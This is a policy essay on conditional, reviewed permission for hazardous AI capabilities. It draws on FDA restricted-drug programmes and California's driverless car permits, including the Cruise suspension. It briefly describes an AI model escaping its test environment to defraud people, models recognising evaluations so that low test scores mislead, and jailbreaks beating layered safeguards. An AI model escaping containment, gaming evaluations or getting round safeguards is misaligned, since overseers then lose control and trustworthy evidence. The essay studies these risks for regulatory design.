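# Conditional permission for hazardous AI capabilities under repeated outside review

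## What conditional permission is and what it is made of

Conditional permission is permission to have or use a hazardous capability that lasts only while stated safeguards are in place and pass outside review. A hazardous capability is something a system can do that could cause severe harm through misuse or loss of control, such as breaking into computer networks or helping somebody make a biological weapon. Some of these capabilities are also useful. A model that finds software vulnerabilities, for example, can help people fix them as well as exploit them. Conditional permission is an attempt to allow such capabilities safely, instead of banning them or leaving them unrestricted.

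That depends on details that a phrase like "allowed with safeguards" hides. Six questions bring them out.

1. What triggers the rule? The trigger is the test or threshold that brings a system under it, for instance a score on a hacking test or an amount of computing power used in training.
2. What does the rule permit, and for whom? A common answer is restricted access, the release of a capability only to vetted users for stated purposes.
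3. Which safeguards apply at which stage? A safeguard is a measure that lowers the chance or the size of harm, such as a filter, an identity check or monitoring. A stage is a step in the system's life, from training to everyday operation.
4. Who reviews? Outside review means examination by people whom the permission holder neither employs nor directs.
5. How often? Recurring review is outside review that happens again on a fixed date or after a stated event, such as a major update.
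6. What happens when a safeguard fails? The usual tool is suspension, the temporary withdrawal of the permission. A rule can also narrow the permission or end it for good.

The same six questions apply to every case that follows, from restricted medicines to proposed licences for AI models. A licence is permission that the law requires before an activity may begin. Conditional permission is often a licence, but a company can also impose the same structure on its customers by contract.

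A scheme can set conditions and require reporting but still lack outside review. Amazon's framework for its most capable models makes public release depend on safeguards and requires staff to report any model that crosses a danger threshold. But in the passage quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Amazon's senior leadership reviews the safeguard tests and makes the go/no-go decision. The passage mentions no outside reviewer, so Amazon, the permission holder, judges its own compliance.

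### Five stages and their safeguards

Most of the AI cases concern frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable at a given time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) includes models up to a year behind the state of the art. Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, follow such a model from data collection through training to deployment and monitoring, and treat a company's own use of the model and its release to customers as one stage. A rule needs to divide that stage further, because different people can do harm at each point. This gives five stages: training, use inside the company, release to selected users, general release, and operation afterwards.

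A developer can remove dangerous material from a model's training data. Bengio, Clare and colleagues report in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (2025) that this may work better against complex harms, such as help with weapons, than against simple ones, such as offensive text. The method is harder to apply to hacking, because the coding skill customers pay for is much the same skill an attacker wants.

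Inside the company, the typical safeguard is a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with limited internet and file access, meant to contain the model's mistakes. A rule can easily fail to cover this internal stage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that outsiders know particularly little about models that companies use only in-house.

When a company releases a model to selected users, it adds an identity check, establishing who the customer is and what they want the model for before it opens access. At general release the company mostly lacks this knowledge and relies instead on a classifier, a separate model that flags or blocks dangerous requests and answers. Attackers respond with jailbreaks, ways of getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. For major models released between April 2024 and July 2025, Bengio and colleagues found that attackers using specially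 crafted inputs still succeeded about half the time when they had ten tries. If the tries are independent, each has roughly a 7% chance of success, so a safeguard that stops 93% of attempts can still fail against an attacker who keeps trying.

Once the model is in operation, the developer monitors how people use it and keeps the means to switch it off. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) places "interruptibility" at this stage in its principles for AI agents. All of this assumes that the developer still controls the model. When a developer publishes a model's parameters (known as open weights), anyone can run or alter the model, and there is no central place to monitor its use and no way to recall the copies.

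Developers stack these safeguards in the hope that one catches what another misses. How much the stack helps depends on whether the layers fail together. Suppose the model's trained refusals miss one attack in two, the classifier misses one in ten, and monitoring misses one in five. If the failures are independent, one attack in a hundred gets through (1/2 × 1/10 × 1/5). If the same trick defeats all three layers, as many as one in ten can get through, which is no better than using the classifier alone. A reviewer who tests each layer separately cannot tell these two situations apart.

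Somebody also has to put the arrangement into a form that a reviewer can challenge. One such form is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, break it into an objective, the arguments that the system meets it, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which they hold. The system counts as unsafe until the developer makes a convincing case that it is safe. In their sketch, the objective is a yearly probability below one in ten million that the system causes an event with a thousand or more deaths. The scope includes a margin for a year of expected improvement in prompting and tools, and the developer must write a new case once improvement has used up that margin.

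That expiry clause makes the format suitable for a permission that must be justified again at each renewal. No test of a language model can directly measure a probability of one in ten million, so the safety case depends almost entirely on its argument. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work in the industries that already use them, and that critics say they give false assurance.

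### Bans, approvals, disclosure and liability

The simplest alternative is a ban. Banning a capability that is both useful and dangerous gives up all of its lawful benefit but removes only part of the danger, since criminals and hostile governments do not obey bans. With hacking, the lost benefit includes safety, because defenders use the same capability to find flaws before attackers do. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* notes that it is hard to restrict harmful uses without slowing these defenders. Bans make better sense where no safeguard reduces the danger enough.

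One-time approval puts all the scrutiny before release. The regulator requires tests, studies the results and says yes or no, and a useful but dangerous capability that passes faces no further review. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, attribute the power of such schemes to the combination of required tests and a veto. The regulator's standard is probably higher than the firm's own, so firms test more than they otherwise would, and a firm with more products on the way has reason to stay on good terms with the regulator. However, the decision covers only the product as it was on the day. A pill stays the same after approval, but developers go on training a model after its release and connect it to new tools, and its users find better ways of prompting it.

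Drug regulators continue to oversee drugs after approving them. Carpenter and Ezell describe how regulators order further trials, collect reports of side effects and can take a product off the market, so their practice is closer to conditional permission than the slogan "an FDA for AI" suggests. Drug regulators have the advantage of knowing roughly what can go wrong, such as liver damage, and being able to see who is developing what. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that regulators would know either well enough for frontier AI. This is a problem for conditional permission too, because a reviewer who returns every quarter still has to know what to look for.

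A duty to disclose leaves the capability in use but requires the developer to tell the authorities about it. The EU AI Act, for example, requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that such duties are valuable because they protect regulators from "unknown unknowns", dangers in models that they have no information about. But disclosure alone can't stop a dangerous use; someone must be able to verify the information, and someone must have the power to act on it. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, by Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, argues that disclosure works only if agencies have the expertise and capacity to verify what they receive.

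Liability also leaves the capability in use, and makes the company pay only after the harm is done. *Liability for misuse of models*, which discusses a proposal by Dean Ball, gives a clear case in which an OpenAI model escapes from its test environment and starts defrauding people on the internet, and OpenAI could, and likely should, have to answer for it in court. The prospect of paying damages gives a company a reason to be careful if victims can trace the harm to the company and it has enough money to cover it. But a hospital whose network goes down may never learn which model wrote the attack, and no company has enough money to cover a large enough disaster.

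These rules can coexist. A conditional permission normally includes a duty to disclose, because reviewers need information, and a small ban on the uses it leaves out. It adds the power to withdraw permission before any harm has happened, solely because a safeguard has failed.

### An invented example

Suppose a company trains a model called Sieve that reads a program's code and lists its security flaws. Sieve is fictional, but existing AI systems have a similar capability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a competition in which an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, and leaves open whether attackers or defenders will benefit more from this capability.

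A test score triggers the rule. Sieve is covered because it finds more than half of the flaws in a set of programs that its developer has never seen. A threshold of computing power would be easier to check, but it might not filter out safe models, a problem that *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed design for government approval of AI models, lists among its five main difficulties. Test scores can also mislead. Models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, according to the 2026 safety report, so a low score is weaker evidence than it seems.

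The rule permits banks, hospitals and the maintainers of widely used software to search code they own or maintain. They may not search other people's code or have Sieve turn a flaw into a working attack.

During training, the developer teaches Sieve to refuse requests for attack code. Inside the company, Sieve runs in a sandbox, and staff need a colleague's approval to take results out. Selected users pass an identity check and prove that they control the code they submit. If a version goes on general release, a classifier blocks searches for software flaws but allows ordinary programming help. Afterwards, analysts watch for patterns that no single request would show, such as one account examining the software of fifty unrelated firms.

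A government testing institute does the outside review, with enough access to attack Sieve with the classifier on and with it off. Testing with it off shows how much Sieve's safety depends on the classifier. The institute repeats the review every three months, before every major update, and whenever somebody publishes a working jailbreak.

The right response to a failure depends on what failed. If a tester gets past the classifier in week nine, the developer suspends the general release, but vetted users keep their access because the identity checks still hold. If a hospital's login turns up for sale, that hospital loses access until it has fixed the breach, and everyone else keeps theirs. If somebody steals the model's weights, a rule that only suspends access would do harm, because the banks and hospitals would lose Sieve while the thief kept it. It would probably be better to widen the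 defenders' access quickly, so that they can fix their flaws before the thief reaches them.

Even if every safeguard holds, the permission may do little good, because the benefit comes from flaws that vetted users repair during the restricted period. If the hospitals have no staff to repair what Sieve finds, it mainly produces a list of unrepaired flaws.

### The proposal of 2023

A July 2023 white paper, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), had already combined most of these parts. Written by 24 people from universities, policy institutes and AI companies, it starts from three problems: dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, misuse of a released model is hard to prevent, and capabilities spread fast. An example of the third came earlier that year, when Meta let researchers apply for the weights of its model LLaMA and users posted them on several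 websites within a week.

The remedy in *Frontier AI Regulation* has four standing parts. Developers would assess a model's dangers, outside experts would scrutinise it, the assessed risk would determine how the developer could deploy it, and the assessment would continue after release. In the paper's example, a model with no severe risk would face no extra restrictions. A model with no discovered severe risk but real uncertainty would get close monitoring, perhaps for 12 months. A model with severe risks that no safeguard could reduce with enough confidence would stay unreleased, and the developer should consider deleting it. An intermediate class has "some severe risks discovered, but some safe use-cases". The paper's illustration is an assistant that helps to create vaccines but could also, without strong safeguards, predict which pathogens would escape them. For this class the paper proposes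 identity checks, limits on further training by customers, prohibited applications and strict monitoring, which together amount to conditional permission, though the paper does not use that term.

The proposal also includes a weaker form of the review cycle. Developers would repeat a light version of the risk assessment regularly, "e.g., every 3 months", and before large updates, and would keep the ability to withdraw a model at short notice. They would run the quarterly check themselves, but outsiders would have to be able to examine proposed changes quickly.

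The authors described a deployment licence that would be "granted and sustained" only if the developer demonstrated compliance with safety standards. They thought licensing was warranted only for the highest-risk activities and possibly excessive for the systems of the day, which did not yet appear to them to have capabilities this severe. In a short summary under the same title, Anderljung, Schuett and Trager left open whether a licensing regime was warranted or feasible at that point. They also disclosed that some co-authors worked for Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft, and called the resulting suspicion of bias "healthy".

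A year later, *Certified Safe* turned the idea into a sequence of three steps: an authorisation before training, a negotiated list of requirements during training, and a document after training that sets the legal conditions of deployment and the safety measures that must continue. The first difficulty it lists is that a firm might bypass this process, for instance by using the model in-house without approval.

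## Dangerous medicines sold under restricted-use programmes in the United States

Medicines have a much longer record of conditional permission than AI. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which drugs companies may sell in the United States. A 2007 law lets it approve a drug that works but can kill or maim, on condition that the manufacturer runs a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS), a plan for controlling specific dangers of that drug. The FDA approved 199 of these plans between March 2008 and the end of 2011.

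Without a REMS, the FDA must either leave a dangerous drug on the market or withdraw it. According to RAPS's *Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies for US Drug Development*, a handbook for people who work with drug regulators, it is easier to adjust a REMS than to withdraw a product. Patients come to depend on a drug, so a regulator whose only sanction is to take it away from all of them will probably hesitate to do so.

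### The legal test and the safeguards

The U.S. Code section *Risk evaluation and mitigation strategies* lets the FDA require such a strategy (a REMS) if it finds that a drug's benefits would not otherwise outweigh its risks. Before approval, the FDA must consider how many people will probably use the drug, how serious their disease is, how much benefit to expect, how long treatment lasts, how serious and common the side effects are, and whether the active ingredient is new. None of these factors has a numerical threshold, so a company can't design a drug to narrowly avoid a REMS, but it also can't be sure in advance whether the FDA will require one.

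The FDA can apply the test again once a drug is on sale. It did this with Wellbutrin after reports of suicide-related events among patients taking it to stop smoking, according to *FDA Lacks Comprehensive Data to Determine Whether Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies* (2013), an audit by the health department's Office of Inspector General.

The lightest plans consist of a leaflet for patients. Others also set out how doctors will be informed. The heaviest contain "elements to assure safe use", which the FDA may require only if it would otherwise refuse or withdraw approval. The FDA can require certified prescribers, certified pharmacies, dispensing only in places such as hospitals, proof that a patient can take the drug safely (such as a laboratory result), continued monitoring of the patient, and enrolment in a registry. Only 32 of the 199 plans had such elements, which are the medical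 version of restricted access.

The law also requires each safeguard to address a specific risk on the drug's label, avoid unduly burdening patients' access to the drug, and disrupt the health care system as little as practicable. A company that breaks the terms can be fined up to $250,000 per violation, or up to $10 million if the violations continue, and it may not ship the drug until it complies.

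For brand-name drugs, the manufacturer must also assess whether the plan is working. The U.S. Code requires the first assessment within 18 months of the plan's approval, and the standard timetable adds others at three and seven years. The FDA often asks for assessments every six or twelve months when the danger is especially serious. After three years, it can drop the timetable if it decides that the manufacturer has adequately identified the risks and brought them under control.

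### Thalidomide, step by step

Thalidomide treats multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, and a skin complication of leprosy. It also causes severe birth defects, and the boxed warning in NDC List's *Thalomid Capsule* states that a single capsule during pregnancy is enough. The aim of the programme is therefore to keep the drug away from every pregnancy. For a woman who could become pregnant, it works roughly like this:

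1. The doctor obtains certification from the programme. Guideline Central's *Thalidomide (Thalomid) Drug Information* limits prescribing to certified doctors and dispensing to certified pharmacists.
2. The patient has a pregnancy test 10 to 14 days before her first prescription and another in the last 24 hours before it. She can have the drug only if the results are negative.
3. The doctor explains the dangers, and the patient signs an agreement. In the June 2013 version of Celgene's *THALOMID (thalidomide) Patient-Physician Agreement Form*, she confirms that she will not become pregnant during treatment, will not share the capsules and will not donate blood until four weeks after stopping. If she refuses to sign the form's authorisation, she can't have the drug.
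4. The doctor prescribes at most 28 days' supply, with no refills, as Hill Physicians explain to their patients.
5. A registered pharmacy fills the prescription within seven days. If more than seven days pass after the pregnancy test, the patient needs a new one.
6. The patient repeats the test every week for the first four weeks, then every four weeks, or every two weeks if her cycle is irregular. She also sees her doctor and completes a compulsory confidential survey every month.

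A woman with a regular cycle takes about 18 pregnancy tests in her first year of treatment. Men must also register and agree to use condoms with any partner who is or could become pregnant, because semen may contain the drug.

Lenalidomide, a related drug, has a similar programme. Its instructions require the pharmacist to contact Lenalidomide REMS before filling each prescription, enter the pharmacy's number, the authorisation number on the prescription and the quantity of capsules, and obtain a confirmation number. The pharmacist must also report any suspected pregnancy to the programme within 24 hours.

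Celgene, the manufacturer of thalidomide, instructed doctors in 2013 to report every pregnancy to the FDA's reporting system for side effects. By signing the programme's agreement, patients also let doctors and pharmacies share their medical information with Celgene, which can use it to evaluate the programme. Celgene therefore holds much of the evidence about whether the restrictions on its own drug work.

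The best feature of this design is that permission expires regularly. A patient with a missing test or a late prescription gets no capsules, so nobody has to notice a failure and order a suspension. However, a woman who conceives just after a negative test could take the drug for almost four weeks before the next one, and a single capsule can harm the fetus. The programme therefore still depends on birth control, and it has little more than the patient's word that she is using it.

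### How well the reviews worked

Beyond the monthly checks on patients, the programme as a whole is reviewed. The manufacturer writes an assessment and the FDA reviews it, but the law doesn't require the FDA to repeat the manufacturer's work. The FDA is an outside reviewer, since no drug company employs or directs it, but it mostly judges evidence that the manufacturer has selected and collected.

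The inspector general's staff examined how this had worked in the programme's first years. They looked at the 49 plans for which an assessment was due by the end of 2011 and for which the FDA had supplied its review. They compared each manufacturer's latest assessment with the information the FDA had requested, then read the FDA's conclusions. They did not themselves measure harm to patients.

In 23 of the 49 cases, the manufacturer left out something the FDA wanted. One company, for example, did not say how many pharmacies had lost their authorisation for breaking the rules. FDA reviewers recommended telling the manufacturer about the gap in only 6 of the 23 cases. Ten assessments arrived late, by a median of 17 days.

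| Heaviest safeguard in the plan | Met all goals | Did not meet all goals | FDA could not tell | FDA gave no verdict | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elements to assure safe use | 1 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 19 |
| Plan for informing doctors | 2 | 10 | 5 | 2 | 19 |
| Patient leaflet | 4 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 11 |
| All plans | 7 | 21 | 17 | 4 | 49 |

The top row is the worrying one, because it covers the drugs that the FDA would not allow at all without these safeguards. The FDA had evidence of full success for one of the nineteen programmes. The other eighteen may still have protected patients. When a plan missed its goals, it was usually because patients or doctors did not know enough about the risks, and a pharmacy can refuse an unsafe prescription even if the patient has never read the leaflet. But the FDA could not show that the safeguards in those eighteen were working, and all nineteen drugs had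 stayed on the market.

Repeated review didn't help much. Where the inspector general's staff could compare two successive assessments, 19 of the 22 deficiencies the FDA had found in the earlier one remained in the later one. This was partly because the FDA had no legal power to punish a company for leaving out information the agency had merely requested. It could punish a company for missing a deadline in the statute, but had not yet done so. The inspector general recommended that the FDA seek the power to punish omissions too. The FDA accepted the other six recommendations outright, but agreed only that it should consider this one if Congress reopened the law.

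The FDA also fell behind on its own duties. It aimed to finish reviews within 60 days when it wasn't discussing changes with the manufacturer. It missed that target in 28 of 29 cases, though usually by only a week or two. The law also required it to evaluate the safe-use elements of at least one drug every year. By the end of 2011 it had done this once, for the acne drug isotretinoin, and it struggled to tell what the programme had achieved, partly because nobody had recorded how much people used the drug before the restrictions began. In 2016 Congress changed the required frequency from "at least annually" to "periodically", according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code.

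These figures describe a young programme, and Congress has since strengthened one part of it by requiring every assessment from 2012 on to address how far the plan is meeting each of its goals. Still, a manufacturer goes on selling its drug when its data are missing, whereas a pharmacy does not dispense thalidomide to a patient if her test result is missing.

Fast-acting fentanyl products show how such weaknesses can affect patients. They are strong opioids for cancer patients whose bodies are already used to opioids, and they can stop the breathing of people who are not. Two of them, Abstral and Onsolis, were among the nineteen drugs in the top row of the table. A published study of the fentanyl programme later found that many patients who received these products should not have. One likely reason is that opioid tolerance is harder to verify than pregnancy, which a pharmacist can check by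 asking for a test result. Tolerance depends on what the patient has been taking, possibly from another pharmacy.

### Ending the clozapine programme

The burden of a safeguard can outweigh its benefit even when the safeguard works. In the National Center for Health Research's *NCHR Testimony at FDA Meeting on Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies (REMS)*, a former hospital pharmacist recalls that some orders for REMS drugs took an hour or more, with over 300 orders to check in an eight-hour shift. That is about a minute and a half per order on average, so an hour-long order takes the time of almost forty others. This is one person's recollection, but it suggests why busy staff might cut corners, as the pharmacist feared they did.

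Clozapine is the clearest case of the FDA deciding that a programme's benefits no longer justified its burden. The drug treats schizophrenia in patients whom other drugs have not helped, including some at risk of suicide. It can also cause severe neutropenia, a dangerous shortage of infection-fighting white blood cells, which regular blood tests can catch early. HealthDay's *FDA makes access to clozapine easier for patients with schizophrenia* (2025) reports that the programme required these tests weekly, then every two weeks, then monthly. The results went into a database, and pharmacists had to check them before handing over the drug.

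This programme has the same design as the one for thalidomide, but here withholding the drug is also dangerous. A patient who misses a blood test may lose the only drug that controls a severe mental illness. People with schizophrenia may also find it especially hard to keep up with a strict schedule of tests and paperwork. Patients and caregivers told the FDA that the programme was sometimes a barrier to getting the medicine.

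According to the FDA's *Information on Clozapine*, each manufacturer ran its own patient registry until September 2015, when a single programme replaced them. The new programme showed signs of trouble early on. In November 2015, the FDA extended the deadlines for doctors and pharmacies to get certified, partly so that patients would not lose access. By September 2023 it was not enforcing certain parts of the programme, and it began a full re-evaluation.

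In its re-evaluation, the FDA examined whether the danger had changed since the drug's approval in 1989, whether doctors now understood it better, and how consistently they carried out the blood tests. It worked with a Boston hospital and the Department of Veterans Affairs, and used its own safety-monitoring system. Together the studies covered 20 years of data. FDA (2025) reported that the risk is greatest in the first months of treatment and never falls to zero. But more doctors appeared to understand it than in 1989, and medical training and guidelines had improved. In November 2024 two advisory committees generally agreed that blood testing should continue, but that doctors no longer needed to document it or train for it through the programme.

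In February 2025 the FDA stopped expecting anyone to take part in the programme, which formally ended on 13 June. The FDA still recommends that doctors test their patients' blood, but pharmacists no longer need to see the results. It expects the change to improve access, though this has not yet been confirmed.

The case shows that regulators need a way to remove conditions from a permission as well as add them, and that removing them takes evidence. The FDA had to know how dangerous the drug still was and what the paperwork added to ordinary medical care. Lighter programmes are much easier to end. By the end of 2011 the FDA had dropped 100 of its 199 plans, but 92 of those 100 consisted only of leaflets, and just one had elements to assure safe use.

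### From medicines to AI models

An AI company could, in principle, copy much of the thalidomide programme. It could register its users, give them access for 28 days at a time and cut them off if a required check is missing. It is harder to say whether a regulator could oversee such a scheme as the FDA oversees drugs, a question Carpenter and Ezell examine in detail.

They define approval regulation as a system in which the regulator uses the results of required tests to decide whether a firm may carry out all, part or none of a later activity, such as selling a product. This definition leaves room for restricted permission, since the regulator can approve only part of the activity. They argue that such a system works for medicines because the regulator knows the likely harms and the firms involved, can identify the product itself, and can see that a firm is running a trial.

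The first difficulty in applying this approach to AI is defining the product. The FDA can pool the experiences of thousands of patients to predict how a drug such as thalidomide will affect the next one, because they all take the same molecule. Once somebody has altered an AI model, it is unclear whether the earlier test results still apply or whether the altered model needs a new approval. This would badly weaken the REMS timetable, because a report on a model after 18 months may describe a version that nobody uses any more.

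Carpenter and Ezell add that a failed drug usually sits harmlessly on a shelf, but someone can steal an unreleased model and run it. They therefore ask whether approval should come before a large training run, or even before a company operates the data centre that stores the model. A REMS is of little help with this question because its safeguards mostly govern how doctors, pharmacists and patients handle a finished product.

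Deep uncertainty is a further obstacle. Regulators may be able to list the possible harms but have no sound way to estimate their probabilities, a situation called "Knightian" uncertainty after the economist Frank Knight. Worse, they may be unable to list the harms at all. The FDA knows what harm thalidomide causes, who is at risk and which test to order, whereas testers of frontier models mostly look for dangers that somebody has already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare this to the stress tests that US regulators ran before the 2008 financial crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

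This objection is strong against a general verdict that a model is "safe", but weaker when the hazardous capability is specific and testable. A reviewer can check whether a model finds software flaws, and whether a filter stops it from doing so for a stranger, without predicting everything else the model might do. *Certified Safe* notes that by May 2024 the FDA had approved more than 800 medical devices that use AI. Their narrow medical purposes probably make them much easier to test than a general-purpose model.

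If the thalidomide programme fails for one patient, the damage is terrible but confined to one pregnancy, and the FDA can tighten the rules before the next. A dangerous AI model could harm many people at once, including people in countries that never approved it. Carpenter and Ezell conclude that common minimum rules between countries matter far more for AI than for medicines, since developers could otherwise move to wherever the rules are weakest. Reviewing every 18 months is tolerable when failures harm one patient at a time and can be detected statistically, but if a single failure could be a catastrophe, the reviewer has to find the weakness before anybody exploits it.

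Medicines also benefit from institutions that do not yet exist for AI. Doctors and pharmacists can lose their licences, insurers keep lists of the products they will pay for, and courts hear claims from injured patients. A REMS assigns new tasks to people who already controlled patients' access to the drug. In AI, one company often trains a model and another offers it to the public, and the second company may lack the expertise or inside information to test it properly. When a model's weights are open, there may be nobody who controls access as a pharmacist does.

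Even with these advantages, the FDA has trouble enforcing conditions after approval. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had fulfilled 26 of their 85 commitments to run further studies and had submitted 8 more for review. Together with the inspector general's findings, this suggests that follow-up is the weakest part of drug regulation. Conditional permission relies on follow-up, so an AI regulator modeled on the FDA would have to do it better, and would need many more people than AI oversight has now. For comparison, US government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022.

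Carpenter and Ezell see enforcement and the lack of established warning signs for catastrophic risk as the two greatest obstacles to approval regulation for AI, but they think both could shrink. Training a frontier model takes so much computing power that the firms supplying it may be able to detect an undeclared project. If training costs keep rising, only a few large developers may remain, and they would be easier to supervise. Cheaper training methods would make enforcement harder.

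They think the history of drug regulation could be a better model for AI than its present form. In 1906 the US government could inspect medicines and remove them from sale, but it had no general power to block them beforehand. Review before sale came in the 1930s, and proof that a drug works became compulsory only in 1962. Each step relied on better pharmacology, statistics and clinical trials. AI regulators could likewise begin with registration and incident reports, and use what they learn to design better tests. They might eventually find something like the "surrogate endpoints" of drug trials, which are early measurements, such as tumour growth, that stand in for the outcome people care about. The rules could also spread to other countries, as European drug regulators were once more lenient than the FDA but moved towards the American standard over time.

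*Certified Safe* makes a more confident case for approval, but it too puts preparation first. It sets out three urgent recommendations and four more that governments should seriously pursue before they apply approval rules to frontier models. Both works therefore depend on there being time to prepare. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that there may not be, because the most severe risks could arise while regulators are still learning, and the damage could be hard to undo. Drug law improved partly in response to crises, which is a poor model for a technology whose first major crisis might be far larger than any caused by a medicine.

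## Driverless car permits in California

California lets companies run driverless cars on public roads, but it grants permission in stages and can narrow or suspend it at any time. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether the cars may drive. The California Public Utilities Commission, which also oversees ride-hailing firms such as Uber, decides whether they may carry paying passengers. Like the FDA, the DMV relies heavily on what companies report about their own products. But driverless cars operate in public, where police officers, firefighters and passers-by can see them fail.

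### From safety driver to paid service

California's DMV adopted its current rules in April 2026 in two documents, both titled *Order to Adopt*. One covers testing and the other covers deployment, meaning any use outside a test programme. The rules apply to every car whose software can do all the driving, at least under set conditions, without a person controlling or monitoring it.

According to the California DMV's announcement, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must first test with a safety driver, who sits at the wheel and can take over at any moment. It must then test without one before it can apply to deploy. Test cars may carry members of the public, but only for free.

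| Stage | Main entry conditions | Reports owed | Grounds for suspension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with a safety driver | Insurance, qualified test drivers, safety case | Collisions, system failures, hard braking | Unreasonable risk to the public |
| Testing without a driver | 50,000 miles of testing with a driver, a remote link to the car, a plan for dealing with emergency services | Collisions, hard braking, cars that get stuck | Unreasonable risk to the public |
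| Deployment | 50,000 miles of testing without a driver, test data, safety case | Collisions on the federal timetable; miles, system failures and stuck cars every quarter | Unreasonable risk, lapsed insurance, misleading information, undisclosed functions, an open recall of the driving software |
| Paid driverless rides (Public Utilities Commission) | DMV permit, application open to public comment, commission vote | Data on the service throughout the programme | Loss of the DMV permit, breach of commission rules |

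The required test mileage is low. The United States has about one road death per 80 million miles of driving, so the DMV can learn almost nothing about fatal crashes from 50,000 miles without a death. Those miles can show whether a car handles ordinary traffic, but evidence about rare accidents has to come from the later stages.

Each deployment permit is tied to an "operational design domain", the conditions in which the system is meant to drive, such as particular roads, speeds, hours and weather. The company must certify that the car can't drive itself outside those conditions. It also describes its safety case, which has to cover equipment faults, the behaviour of the AI, cybersecurity and daily operations. The DMV may consult outside experts about the safety case, but does not have to. To be approved, the system must pose no "unreasonable risk", a standard with no numerical threshold.

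To add a new type of road, a new area or longer hours, the company has to apply again with an updated safety case and at least 25,000 more test miles. Software updates are not on the list of changes that need approval, although an update can change how a car behaves on roads the DMV has already approved.

Testing permits need renewal, but a deployment permit has no expiry date. It lasts until the DMV suspends or revokes it or the company gives it up. So, unlike the permission for thalidomide, it ends only if someone notices a problem and acts.

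The DMV normally gives 30 days' notice before suspending a permit, but it can suspend one immediately if a company has misrepresented safety information or if its cars pose an "imminent hazard", meaning a substantial likelihood of severe injury before an investigation could finish. The DMV therefore doesn't need to know the cause first. The company can demand a hearing within 21 days, but the suspension stays in force in the meantime, and the hearing officer is the DMV's director or one of its employees. The DMV can also suspend a company's permit for ignoring a request for information, a power that the FDA lacked.

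A company that wants to sell rides must then get approval from a second agency, the California Public Utilities Commission. The public can review the company's application, which the commission decides by resolution. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that the DMV's new rules leave the commission's requirements unchanged.

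### Cruise in 2023

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), is an example of a company that lost this permission. Electrek's *Go home, Cruise, you're drunk* (2023) reports that Cruise could at first charge for driverless rides only at night. On 10 August 2023 the commission voted 3–1 to let Cruise and its rival Waymo sell rides across San Francisco at all hours. A week later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine. The DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet in the city, and Cruise agreed to run at most 50 driverless cars by day and 150 by night.

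On 2 October a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman trapped underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise staff met DMV officials the next day. The DMV said that the video Cruise showed ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned of the dragging from another government agency. The DMV received the full footage on 13 October. Cruise replied that it had shown the whole video. Cruise hired a law firm to investigate. The firm later concluded that staff had wanted the video to "speak for itself", that a poor internet connection had probably interfered with it, and that nobody had told the officials about the dragging. It did not find that Cruise staff had intended to deceive the officials.

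On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and for testing without a driver. *California Suspends GM's Cruise Robotaxis Citing Safety Risks* (Dnistran, 2023) reports that the department accused Cruise of misrepresenting how safe its technology was. Cruise could still test with safety drivers. The suspension had no set length, according to the DMV statement that Government Fleet reproduced. The department told Cruise what it had to do to apply for reinstatement. Cruise soon stopped driverless operations in other states too.

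The car's software mistook the crash for a side impact and began a manoeuvre meant to get the car out of traffic, so a safety feature caused some of the injuries. Engineers can correct such an error, and in November Cruise recalled 950 cars to change the software. Cruise's failure to disclose was harder to repair, because the DMV relied on the company for most of what it knew about the cars and, after the meeting, had reason to doubt all of it. If the crash had been the only problem, a smaller fleet and a software fix might have been enough.

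The penalties, too, were for what Cruise had told the authorities or withheld from them, rather than for the injuries. The commission fined Cruise $112,500 for withholding information. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, fined it $1.5 million for incomplete crash reports. Federal prosecutors added $500,000 after Cruise admitted to submitting a false report.

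In December 2024 GM stopped funding the robotaxi business, after spending more than $10 billion on it. GM cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand, so the suspension was probably only part of the reason. But losing the right to operate was a far more serious threat to the company than the fines, which came to about one five-thousandth of what GM had spent.

### The rules of 2026

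Some of the new rules address weaknesses that the Cruise case exposed. The DMV can now demand video, sensor data, the software version and a list of all similar incidents. Each car must record at least the 30 seconds before a collision, and the company must keep the recording for three years. But in the Cruise crash the dragging came after the collision, so a company could meet this minimum and have no recording of similar dragging. The DMV would also have to know that there was more to ask for.

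Companies testing cars used to file yearly counts of "disengagements", times when the software gave up control or a safety driver took over. Those counts depended partly on how cautious the safety drivers were. Under the new rules, companies regularly report system failures, hard braking and cars that get stuck, along with the miles driven. The mileage matters because a growing fleet can have more crashes even if it drives better. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the company added vehicles, while its crash rate per million miles fell.

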